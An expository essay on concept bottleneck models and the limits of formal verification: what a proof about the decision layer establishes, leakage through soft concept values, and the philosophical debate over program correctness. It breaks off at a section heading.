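# Concept bottlenecks and neural network verification: whether the problem is removed or only moved

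## Concept bottlenecks and the verification of neural networks

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier, usually of images, that works in two steps. A neural network called the concept predictor turns the image into values for a list of named concepts, such as "red light" or "bone spur". A second function, the decision layer, then computes the output from those values alone. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematically, rather than test on examples, that a network has some required property. The decision layer is often small enough to verify easily, but the concept predictor is about as large as any other image network and usually comes with no proof. The question is what an engineer gains by verifying the decision layer without verifying the concept predictor.

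Consider a car with a forward-facing camera. The concept predictor, written g, takes the camera image x and outputs two concepts: r for "red light" and k for "car in front". Each is 1 if the network's score for that concept passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The decision layer, f, brakes if r = 1 or k = 1. Only four inputs to f are possible:

| r (red light) | k (car in front) | output of f |
|---|---|---|
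| 0 | 0 | drive on |
| 0 | 1 | brake |
| 1 | 0 | brake |
| 1 | 1 | brake |

Comparing these four rows with the rule takes a few seconds and gives a complete proof about f. The table doesn't show whether r is 1 when a red light hangs over the road, because that depends on g, which reduces hundreds of thousands of pixel values to two numbers.

### The model and its training

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the architecture its name and the notation f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Some face and animal classifiers had already predicted attributes first in 2009, but end-to-end networks later overtook them in accuracy.

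Each training example has three parts: an input x, annotations c for the concepts, and a label y. The predictor g maps x to a vector ĉ = g(x) with one number per concept, and f maps ĉ to the prediction. No other path leads from x to the output. Write L_Y for the error in the final prediction and L_C for the error in the concepts. Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train the pair:

- Independent training fits f to the annotated concepts, minimising the sum of L_Y(f(c), y) over the examples, and separately fits g by minimising the sum of L_C(g(x), c). In use, f receives g(x) all the same.
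- Sequential training fits g first, in the same way, and then fits f to g's outputs by minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training fits both at once, minimising the sum of L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c). The number λ > 0 sets how heavily concept errors count. As λ shrinks towards 0, the result approaches an ordinary network whose middle layer has no agreed meaning.

They tested all three on knee x-rays, using ten clinical findings as concepts to predict the severity of arthritis, and on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck caused little loss of accuracy. On the x-rays, the joint and sequential models had a slightly lower root-mean-square error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441, on a scale from 0 to 3). On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of images and the independent model 24.0%, compared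 with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

The training method also affects what a proof about f establishes. Under independent training, f is learned from the annotated concepts, so a rule proved of f is at least about what the annotators meant. Joint training lets the task error reshape the concept values, which allows leakage, meaning that the values carry information that their labels don't describe. In the sequential and joint bird models, f also receives raw scores instead of yes-or-no values, so a proof about f has to cover a continuous range rather than a finite table. This is still easy for a linear f, because a weighted sum over a box of concept values is smallest when each concept is at one end of its range, and the sign of its weight determines which end.

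No such shortcut exists for g. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept and adding the concept error to the training objective. This leaves nearly all of the original network in place as g. For the birds, g is a fine-tuned Inception-v3, a standard deep image network, while f is a single linear layer with 112 × 200 = 22,400 weights. For the knees, g is a ResNet-18, another standard deep network, and f is a small three-layer network that takes ten numbers as input. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks and found that across the field, too, g is typically a high-capacity network and f is most often a linear layer.

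The concepts need not come from human annotators. In many newer systems, a language model proposes a list of concept names and a pretrained vision-language model scores each image against them. Other systems work post hoc, as Knab and colleagues describe, finding recurring patterns in a trained network's representations and then naming them.

### What a verifier proves

A verifier must determine whether a property holds for every input in a set, which is usually infinite, whereas a test runs the network on only some inputs. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) writes such properties as a precondition, which describes the set of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the outputs the network must produce for all of them. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition.

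The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness. Fix one image x₀ and a small number ε. A network N is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x with |x − x₀| ≤ ε in each pixel, class(N(x)) = class(N(x₀)).

Albarghouthi's example is a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1. For the car, x₀ might be one photograph of a red light, and the property would be that r = 1 for every image in which each pixel is within ε of the corresponding pixel in that photograph.

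This is much weaker than proving "g recognises red lights". Albarghouthi says that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat in an image correctly, and that this is why people train a network to do it. Likewise, no known formula over pixel values picks out the images that contain a red light, so engineers have no precondition to give the verifier. They can instead specify robustness around images that somebody has already labelled. A thousand robustness proofs cover a thousand small boxes in the space of images, and the next photograph from the road will almost certainly fall outside all of them.

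### Soundness, completeness and cost

A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it also either proves each property it is given or finds a counterexample. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) divides neural network verification methods into complete and incomplete ones. An incomplete verifier may fail to prove a true property, which wastes some effort. Unsoundness is more dangerous because a false proof can lead a manufacturer to release a faulty braking system.

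A verification method that is sound in theory can still give wrong answers when implemented in software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual competition, in which a tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Even so, the organisers counted 94 answers from one well-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. Rounding is another problem because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs in finite precision.

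Complete verification is also expensive in principle. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also be a fast method for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. The usual argument goes through 3-SAT, the question of whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses with three parts each, such as "a or not-b or d". One of the competition's benchmarks consists of exactly this translation. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1. The network is built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z) for an input z, and a single ReLU is enough for a clause:

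ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − d)

With inputs of 0 or 1, each clause unit equals 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if any part is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of all the clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause holds. Inputs such as 0.5 could also bring this output to 1, even when the formula has no solution. To detect them, two more ReLUs per variable compute the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), and the second output adds up these distances. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of 0. A complete verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

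That describes the worst case, and trained networks are not built to be worst cases. In practice, verifiers rely largely on bound propagation. This method starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes lower and upper limits for every unit in the first layer that hold for all images in the set. Those limits become the input ranges for the second layer, and so on to the output. If the lower limit on the "red light" score is above the threshold, then r = 1 for every image in the set, and the property is proved. If the threshold falls between the two limits, the test is inconclusive. The limits are guaranteed to hold but are usually too wide, because the calculation discards some of the dependence between units at each layer and the excess width accumulates.

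The strongest tools reduce the slack with branch and bound. They split the problem into cases, such as a given ReLU being on or off, compute tighter limits within each case, and keep splitting until they have settled every case or run out of time. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, searches for counterexamples, runs bound propagation without splitting, and returns "unknown" if the limits are too loose. It proved 544 properties in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound, proved 1,982, though it also had a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not.

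α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in that track, but verification is not close to a finished field, at least for images. Nearly a third of the problems concern networks with about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. A set of image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify is a better guide. One of them, for photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the test images that the answer is right and stays right when every pixel changes by up to 2/255 of its range, and 6.6% of its attempts hit the limit of 1,000 seconds. On a harder dataset, with images of 64 × 64 pixels and half that perturbation, the comparable network had 41.2% ordinary accuracy and 27.8% verified accuracy. The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values, but only 18 problems concern it, and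 some of those allow only a single pixel to change.

### Proving the parts separately

Engineers who cannot verify a whole system at once have long verified its components under assumptions about each other. This is assume-guarantee reasoning, and it fits the bottleneck closely. Let X be the set of images that can arise in the system's operating domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to be used. Let A(x, ĉ) be an assumption that relates an image to concept values, and let P(x, y) be the property wanted of the final output y. The rule is:

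1. For every x in X and every ĉ: if A(x, ĉ), then P(x, f(ĉ)).
2. For every x in X: A(x, g(x)).
3. Therefore, for every x in X: P(x, f(g(x))).

The first line concerns only the decision layer, and the second concerns only the concept predictor. The rule is valid because the second line establishes the condition that the first requires.

For the car, P is the property that if x shows a red light or a car in front, the output is "brake". An obvious choice for A is that r = 1 whenever x shows a red light and k = 1 whenever x shows a car in front. Checking the four rows of the table then proves line 1. Line 2 is the claim that g never misses a red light or a car in front in the operating domain, and no one has proved it.

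A can be chosen in different ways. This version already permits false alarms, because a car that brakes for an imaginary red light does not violate P. A weaker version would require only that at least one of r and k is 1 whenever either thing is present. A predictor that mistook every red light for a car would satisfy it, and the car would still brake. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) identifies finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge of the method. A weaker assumption is easier for g to satisfy, but it can also allow outputs that do not match the concept labels.

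Work on autonomous systems divides components in much the same way. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, where established model-checking techniques apply, from the sensor and the perception network, where precise analysis is hard. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a specification for the network from the safety property of the whole system. A neural network verifier then checks the network against that specification, and a theorem prover, a program for building and checking formal proofs, handles the rest. The network can be checked this way only if the verifier can take the derived specification as input.

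The same reasoning can also be used to split a single network into pieces. Duong, Shriver and colleagues do this in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* because verifiers run short of memory on large networks, and networks have grown faster than processor memory. Their assumptions concern numbers inside the network, so a program can compute, refine and check them. That might one day make g tractable as a mathematical object. The assumption in line 2 is harder to handle because it relates a number to an actual red light.

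## What a proof about the decision layer establishes, and the argument that it only moves the problem

Some claims about the car hold without that assumption. An engineer could describe the system with any of the claims below, which sound alike but require very different things of g.

| Kind of claim | The claim for the car | What it requires of g |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted-concept claim | Whenever g outputs r = 1, the car brakes. | g outputs values that f accepts. |
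| Perturbation claim | The car does the same thing for every image within ε of the photograph x₀. | Near x₀, g's outputs never change in a way that changes f's decision. |
| Scene claim | Whenever a red light faces the car, the car brakes. | g never misses a red light in a way that makes f drive on. |

A perturbation claim is purely mathematical, but it depends on g's weights, so a verifier has to analyse the whole predictor. The claim can also be true of a bad system, so only the scene claim would reassure a passenger. If g misses the red light in x₀ and in every image near it, the car drives on in all of them, and the perturbation claim is true because the car's behaviour never changes.

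### A claim that holds for any predictor

Let C be a set of concept vectors, and let P(ĉ, y) be a property that relates a concept vector to the output, such as "if r = 1, then y is 'brake'". The predicted-concept claim follows in two steps:

1. For every ĉ in C: P(ĉ, f(ĉ)).
2. For every image x: g(x) is in C.
3. Therefore, for every image x: P(g(x), f(g(x))).

For any image x, g(x) is in C by line 2, so line 1, the proof about f, applies to it. Line 2 usually holds by construction. The car's thresholds turn every score into 0 or 1, so line 2 needs no further check if C contains all four pairs of values. Other models pass probabilities to f, and C is then the box of all vectors with entries between 0 and 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) defines the decision layer on this box.

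The argument doesn't depend on how g works. Its conclusion holds for photographs taken in fog, images an attacker has altered, and pure noise. It would still hold if someone replaced all of g's weights with random numbers. This is also why the claim is weak, since P refers to r, a number inside the system, and not to the road.

Let R be the set of images in the operating domain that show a red light. "Brakes at every red light" means that f(g(x)) is "brake" for every x in R. Since f drives on only at (0, 0), this is equivalent to g never outputting (0, 0) on R. The proof about f turns a claim about the whole system into an equivalent claim about g, and it cannot do more than that. Suppose a defective predictor outputs (0, 0) for every image. The check of the four rows still succeeds and lines 1 to 3 still hold, but the car never brakes. The four rows are true of this car too, so they cannot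 establish the scene claim on their own.

### Concept vectors that never occur

So far f has had the desired property on every possible input. A learned decision layer may not be so tidy. Suppose that the engineers add a third concept, n for "green light", and train f as a linear layer that brakes when

2r + 4k − 2n − 1 > 0.

This layer brakes when the red light is the only concept present, where the sum is 1, and when there is a car in front, whatever the lights show. But when r = 1, n = 1 and k = 0, the sum is −1 and the car drives on. The property "if r = 1, brake" is false for one of the eight possible vectors, so the proof fails.

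To discard the bad vector, an engineer has to show that no image in the operating domain X makes g output it. The fact that no lamp is red and green at once isn't enough to show this, because a junction can have several lamps and g may make mistakes. Formally, discarding the vector means replacing C with the reachable set g(X), which contains g(x) for every x in X. Line 2 then holds trivially, and line 1 becomes a weaker condition on f. But someone has to determine g(X), which means analysing the whole image network over a set of images that has no formula.

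An approximation of g(X) can fail by being too large or too small. Bound propagation can produce a set that certainly contains g(X), which keeps the proof sound, but the set may be loose enough to include the bad vector even if g(X) does not. Recording g's outputs on test images produces only a subset of g(X), so a proof over it may miss the bad vector.

Raw scores have no fixed limits, so some restriction on C is unavoidable when f receives them, as in the sequential and joint bird models that Koh and colleagues trained. If f is linear and gives any nonzero weight to another concept, an extreme enough score for that concept outweighs the red-light score, and the rule "if the red-light score is above the threshold, brake" is false over the full range.

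Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the system. If g must output exactly one of "red", "green" and "neither", the contradictory vector cannot arise. They can also make f brake on every contradictory vector. Either change restores a proof that doesn't require knowing g's weights, but neither makes g more accurate at detecting red lights.

### A proof about an ordinary image network

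Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, encountered the problem of the reachable set on a real image network. They used an ordinary ResNet18, cut just before its last layer, rather than training a concept bottleneck. The part before the cut, the encoder, turns an image into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. The last layer, the head, is linear and turns those numbers into scores for ten classes such as "truck" and "plane". The network correctly classified 96.73% of test images from RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs annotated for 18 attributes, such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears".

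None of the 512 numbers has a name, so the concepts had to come from elsewhere. Mangal and colleagues used CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in a shared space, where a picture and a fitting caption point in similar directions. For each concept, they averaged the vectors of many captions, such as "a photo of a metallic object", to get one direction q. They then fitted a map z = Mw + d, which takes a ResNet embedding w to an estimate z of CLIP's vector for the same image. The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between z and q. A typical specification is

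if the network outputs "truck", then wheels > ears,

where "wheels > ears" means that the strength of "wheels" exceeds the strength of "ears". Such a specification runs from the output back to the concepts, so it tests whether the network has the expected reasons for its answer. A rule for braking would run the other way.

The main result, Theorem 1, concerns a set of images B and a specification e. Write f_enc for the encoder, f_head for the head and f_enc(B) for the set of embeddings that the encoder produces from images in B. Then

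the whole network satisfies e on B if and only if f_head satisfies e on f_enc(B).

The proof relies on the fact that the predicted class and the strength of every concept depend on the image only through its embedding. Each basic statement in e therefore has the same truth value for an image as for its embedding, and the same is true of statements built from these with "and", "or" and "not".

Mangal and colleagues note that the theorem holds wherever one cuts the network. It would hold even for a cut through the middle of a network whose units have no known meaning, so the reduction from network to head doesn't depend on concepts. The reduction also doesn't eliminate the encoder, because f_enc(B) is the encoder's reachable set.

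Once a set of embeddings is given, the check is easy. To refute the truck specification, a solver looks for an embedding w that meets four conditions:

- each wᵢ lies between a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ;
- the head scores "truck" at least as high as every other class;
- z = Mw + d;
- z·q_ears/|q_ears| > z·q_wheels/|q_wheels|.

The cosines in the last condition involve the length of z, but it appears on both sides and cancels. This leaves a linear program, a search under linear constraints for which fast solvers exist. If no such w exists, the specification holds throughout the box that the limits describe. The head has only 512 × 10 + 10 = 5,130 parameters, and each check took less than a few seconds.

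The limits are the weak point. Mangal and colleagues wanted f_enc(B) for all realistic photographs of a class, but they regard describing realistic images mathematically as an unsolved problem. Instead, they recorded the embeddings of the RIVAL10 photographs that the network classified as, say, "truck", and took the smallest and largest values in each of the 512 dimensions as the limits. A second version used only the correctly classified photographs. A third grouped the photographs by patterns of neuron activity and drew a smaller box around each group, giving 11 boxes for trucks and 10 for cars.

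Such a box contains points that no photograph produces, probably a great many, since a box in 512 dimensions has 2⁵¹² corners and the dataset has 26,000 photographs. A counterexample found in the box may therefore correspond to no image. The box may also leave out the embedding of a new photograph of a truck, and a proof over the box doesn't cover that photograph. A program could check whether each new embedding falls inside the box and rely on the proof only when it does, but it would have no guarantee for embeddings outside it.

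The results were mostly negative, although the test favoured the network. Mangal and colleagues used the annotations to derive 522 comparisons that ought to hold, 72 of them for trucks, and tried to prove only those that already held on the training images more than 95% of the time. The solver still found violations, including a large one of "wheels > colored-eyes" for trucks. Smaller boxes gave smaller violations. Only three boxes satisfied every specification, and each contained a single input.

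Mangal and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CLIP itself, with boxes centred on the average embedding of a class, and found a counterexample in every case. They compare their positive results to local robustness proofs because the properties hold only in small regions. They often attribute the violations to noise in the boxes. This may well be right, but nobody can confirm it without knowing which embeddings real photographs produce.

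Even a successful proof would not have established what "wheels" means. On test images, the fitted map from ResNet18 embeddings to CLIP embeddings had an R² of 0.786, so it accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. The ResNet18 classified one photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classified it correctly. When CLIP's classifier was given the ResNet18 embedding through the map, it also classified the photograph as a ship. The concept values come from the same embedding as the classification, so they can reproduce the mistake they are supposed to expose. Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only with respect to the meaning the map gives each word. They checked the map statistically, and for trucks the expected comparisons held at high rates on test images, except for comparisons involving the concept "text".

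A trained bottleneck would improve on this by needing no fitted map to another model, since its concept values are the actual inputs to the decision layer. The reachable set would still be unknown, and the connection between label and scene would still be unproved.

### The relocation argument

A sceptic can turn these difficulties into a general argument:

1. Safety requirements concern scenes, such as a red light over the road.
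2. Getting from predicted concepts to scenes requires g to be correct.
3. g is about as large as the network that the bottleneck model replaced.
4. The correctness of g is no easier to state or prove than the correctness of that network.

Therefore, a proof about f only moves the verification problem into g. This argument is largely right for claims about the scene, but each premise needs some correction.

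Some safety requirements concern only the system's output, not the scene. Suppose that f outputs a braking force and its last step caps that force at a maximum b. Then f(g(x)) ≤ b for every image x, whatever g does. This guarantee covers the whole system, and it matters because braking too hard could cause a rear-end collision. But the same cap at the end of an ordinary network gives the same guarantee with the same one-line proof, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the concept bottleneck.

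Requirements on the decision rule are a better exception. A hospital might insist that the predicted severity of arthritis never falls when the value for "bone spur" rises. An ordinary network has no bone-spur value, so this requirement can't be applied to it, but a verifier can check it on a small f with ten inputs. The proof is more useful if a person supplies the concepts. Koh and colleagues let a radiologist overwrite a wrong concept value and pass the corrected one to f. If she sets all ten values herself, g plays no part in the decision, and the proof about f covers everything from her judgement to the output. Koh and colleagues stress that overwriting a value changes the model's predicted concept, not the patient's knee.

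The second premise asks too much of g, since the car brakes even if g mistakes a red light for a car. Linear decision layers with many concepts tolerate errors more generally. Suppose that with every concept correct, species a beats species b by a margin m, and write w_aj and w_bj for the weights that f gives to concept j for the two species. If g gets a set S of yes-or-no concepts wrong, the margin shrinks by at most

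the sum of |w_aj − w_bj| over all j in S.

As long as this sum is less than m for every rival species b, the answer stays the same. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiments, the average concept error was between 3.1% and 3.4%, or about three and a half wrong concepts out of 112 per photograph, yet the models still named the right species for more than three-quarters of the photographs. A correct output is therefore weak evidence that the concepts behind it are correct. In the extreme case, called a reasoning shortcut, g assigns concepts wrongly throughout and the final labels are still right.

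The premise still holds in a weaker form. Whatever tolerance f has, a claim about the scene needs some fact that links g's outputs to what is in front of the camera, and the proof about f doesn't provide one.

The claim that g is large describes current practice, although the formula f(g(x)) does not require it. If small networks were accurate enough, an engineer could train a separate one for each concept and verify each of them. But the survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) reports that designers often start from the layers of a pretrained network. Until someone shows that small concept predictors can compete with large ones on road photographs, the sceptic can reasonably assume that g is large.

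The last premise makes one claim about proving and another about stating, and the sceptic has a stronger case on proving. Naming a network's outputs does not tighten the bounds that a verifier computes for them. Misailovic and Mitra describe a practical workaround for control systems. They construct a simple approximation of the perception network, partly from the system's safety requirements, and prove that the system is safe when the approximation replaces the network. But they say that a formal link between the approximation and the actual network is "well beyond available verification techniques".

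Named concepts only partly help in stating what g should do. Neither "shows a red light" nor "the car should brake" has a formula in terms of pixels. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* points out that perception networks typically learn from labelled data without even informal requirements. A list of named concepts is at least an informal requirement. A person can usually tell from one photograph whether it shows a red light, whereas the right moment to brake also depends on speed and distance. This makes the concept easier to label and its errors easier to count. However, the bird models need 112 such judgements, while an ordinary classifier needs one.

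Easier labelling helps with testing, which is not proof. Koh and colleagues use accuracy on held-out images to estimate how well predicted concepts match true ones, and they warn that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can score highly on a skewed set of images. "Verifiable" sometimes refers to another informal check. *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) ties each concept in a medical image to a region, so that a doctor can inspect where the model found it. This may well catch errors, but it doesn't prove anything about images the doctor hasn't inspected.

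With these corrections, the conclusion is that the hard part of every scene claim remains in g after a proof about f. But the proof does more than move the problem. It also narrows the search for a fault, although about as much of the network remains unproved as before. Suppose the car runs a red light and its log shows r = 0 and k = 0. The investigators know that g failed, because the proof has ruled out an error in the rule that f computes. With an ordinary network, they would have a wrong output and no intermediate value to examine.

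### Whether g is just another sensor

A defender of bottleneck models can accept all this and reply that every proof about a physical system relies on assumptions it doesn't prove. Proofs about aircraft software assume that the altimeter works, and people don't usually conclude that those proofs only move the problem into the altimeter. On this view, g is another instrument whose readings the engineers have to trust.

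The general point has a long history in computer science. On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar signals were reflecting off the rising moon. Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that there is no reason to think a proof that the program was correct would have prevented the alarm. Such a proof compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same simplified model of the world. If the model leaves out the moon, the program and the specification can agree and both be wrong. Smith therefore proposes to replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency". He says that "we have no theory" of the relation between the model and the world.

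Even a simple specification can miss its author's intention. Smith imagines a program that must factor a number C into A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is useless. He also describes how designers specify internal effects instead when external ones are hard to specify. They then prove that a system will raise the voltage on a certain line, when what matters is that it launches a missile only if the attack is real. Similarly, proving "if r = 1, brake" does not prove "brake at a red light".

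In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that algorithms are suitable subjects for deductive proof because they are logical structures, but programs are not, because they are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". Smith's objection concerns the step from the world to the concept values, whereas Fetzer's would apply even to the four-row table, once a chip in a hot car has to compute it.

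Fetzer's article drew angry replies. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published it, protested that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) replied more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* that all applied mathematics has this conditional form, in which a theorem about a model is informative about the world if the model fits. Usually nobody can prove the fit, but experience can justify confidence in it. He thinks the evidence of fit is unusually good for computers, because people built them and understand how they work. Barwise also quotes other critics of Fetzer, who argue that the gap between a physical logic gate and the function it computes is too small to matter.

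Paulson (2025) gives a more practical, modern version of this reply in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*. He writes that engineers must address every simplifying assumption somehow, though not necessarily by formal proof. His example is seL4, an operating system kernel with a full correctness proof. Its developers still test the code that the proof assumes is correct, the configurations that it doesn't cover, the timing, and whether the interface is what they intended. Paulson also mentions CompCert, a partly verified C compiler in which researchers found bugs in the unverified parts. In a second article, *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, he rejects the belief that verification yields no knowledge until it is complete.

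This is a good defence of partial proofs against the claim that a proof about f is worthless, but it doesn't show that g deserves the trust engineers place in an altimeter. An altimeter is a sensor, while g is software that interprets the output of a sensor, the camera. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* lists the camera and the perception network as separate components.

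A camera has a physical error model. Optics and electronics explain how a lens blurs an edge and how noise grows as the light fades, so engineers can measure the errors at a few light levels and predict them at the levels between. Barwise's defence of applied mathematics relies on this kind of regularity. He argues that if the assumptions are close to the truth and the world is "continuous enough", the conclusions will be close to the truth too. Pixel brightness meets that condition well, but the value of r does not, because attackers can flip concept outputs with image changes that people barely notice. Paulson makes a similar point about testing ordinary software, which he compares to a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

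Researchers can build statistical error models for learned predictors. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) does so in a case study on automatic braking, and its guarantee holds with a probability the user specifies. This gives the defender part of what the analogy requires. But the error model comes from data, not from a theory of why the predictor errs, so it offers little help in conditions the data don't represent.

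Smith's examples also suggest a less favorable comparison for g than the analogy does. The radar in Greenland was working and the echoes were real, but the inference from strong echoes to missiles was wrong. He also mentions traffic lights that change when a detector under the road senses enough metal. Cyclists are left waiting because a bicycle contains too little iron, even though the detector works. In both cases the sensor's physics is well understood, and the error is in the rule that connects its readings to things in the world. In a bottleneck model, the camera corresponds to the radar, and g corresponds to the rule that strong echoes mean missiles.

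The designers of the traffic light still had an advantage, because "enough metal means a vehicle" is a short rule, and anyone who reads it can think of bicycles before the system goes into use. The rule g uses to output r = 1 consists of millions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them which red lights g will miss.

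## Whether the decision depends only on the named concepts

Checking the four-row table could prove the car's braking rule because f received only 0s and 1s. Many bottleneck models instead give f the scores themselves, usually as probabilities between 0 and 1. Researchers call these values soft concepts and yes-or-no values hard concepts. With soft concepts, a rule that holds in every row of the table can still fail when scores lie between 0 and 1.

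### A rule that holds only at the corners

Suppose that g outputs two soft concepts, c₁ for "person ahead" and c₂ for "person moving towards the road", and that f brakes when

c₁ + c₂ > 1.2.

The rule to prove is "if both concepts are present, brake". When each value is 0 or 1, the sum is 2 if both concepts are present and at most 1 otherwise, so f brakes exactly when both are present. But suppose g outputs 0.55 and 0.60. Both concepts count as present at a threshold of 0.5, and the car's log would list both, but the sum is 1.15 and the car drives on. The opposite mistake is also possible, since values of 1.0 and 0.3 add up to 1.3 and the car brakes even though the second concept counts as absent.

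A proof therefore has to cover the values the system actually passes to f. "Both present" means c₁ and c₂ can each be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Their smallest possible sum is 1.0, which is below 1.2, so a sound verifier will not prove the rule.

Lowering the braking threshold from 1.2 to 0.99 makes the rule true for the whole square, but f then brakes more often when only one concept is present. A linear f can't avoid this trade-off. To brake exactly when both values are at least 0.5, it would have to drive on at (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). The weighted sum at their midpoint, (0.7, 0.7), is the average of the sums at those two points, so f would drive on there too, although both concepts are present.

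### How concept values carry extra information

In this example the exact size of a concept value affects the decision by accident. Training can also lead the model to encode extra information in that size, which is how leakage arises. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the presence of these features doesn't distinguish them. But g can learn to score "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and f can then identify the animal by comparing the two scores. Joint training favors this because these small differences barely raise the concept error but greatly reduce the error in the final prediction.

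Leakage also occurs when g is not trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, with every 4 and 5 removed. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct values were (0, 0) for every image. A decision layer given these values could do no better than chance (50%) at classifying digits as odd or even. They trained g on the concepts alone and then trained f on g's probabilities, and f was right 69% of the time.

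Their explanation is that g's probability for "is a 4" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so it also reflects the image's general appearance. This probability correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and a model given only each image's position along that direction could tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. Since g learned to predict that both concepts were always absent, its outputs presumably all lay near (0, 0). If so, f made all its useful distinctions near that one corner, and checking f at the four corners would reveal none of them.

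In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues left out a concept that the task needed. They drew three independent random numbers and set the label to 1 if at least two were positive, but gave the model concepts for the signs of only two of them. Those two signs determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the label depends on the third sign, which a model can only guess, so the best possible accuracy from the two signs alone is 75%. A network trained on the two true signs reached that accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck model exceeded 90%, so its two concept values must also have carried information about the third sign.

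Having more concepts allows more leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also created meaningless concepts by dividing digit images along random planes in pixel space. With 100 of these, a model could classify digits as odd or even with 92.4% accuracy from soft values and 78.3% from hard ones, compared with 99% from the pixels. So even hard values can contain far more information than their names suggest. The bird models have 112 concepts, and eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 200 species its own code. If the task error can influence g, thresholding alone doesn't prevent some of g's concepts from serving as such a code.

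### Channels that bypass the concepts

Some models give f a second input that has no concept labels. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes this as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unconstrained representation of the image. Designers usually add this input because the concept list lacks something the task requires. The model no longer has the form f(g(x)), although papers often still call it a concept bottleneck.

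Opsahl and Antun (2024), in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*, built three models of this kind to get good accuracy from little training data. Two have a skip connection, which carries information around the concept layer and then adds it to the concept values or places it beside them. The third predicts the concepts at successive layers and passes them to the output together with the last hidden layer. When they rounded the concept values to 0 or 1 on the bird dataset, the ordinary bottleneck model became substantially less accurate, but the hybrids' accuracy changed little. The hybrids evidently got much of the information they needed through paths that bypassed the concept values.

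A proof about f then has to cover every possible ψ(x) as well as every possible concept vector. Suppose that f brakes when a + v·ψ(x) > 0, where a is the total contribution of the concepts and v holds the weights on the bypass. If every entry of ψ(x) lies between −B and B, the bypass can lower the sum by at most

B × (the sum of |v_j| over all j).

The rule "if r = 1, brake" holds for every image if a exceeds this amount whenever r = 1. If ψ(x) is unbounded, the proof fails, just as it does with unbounded concept scores.

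### An attack that leaves the concepts unchanged

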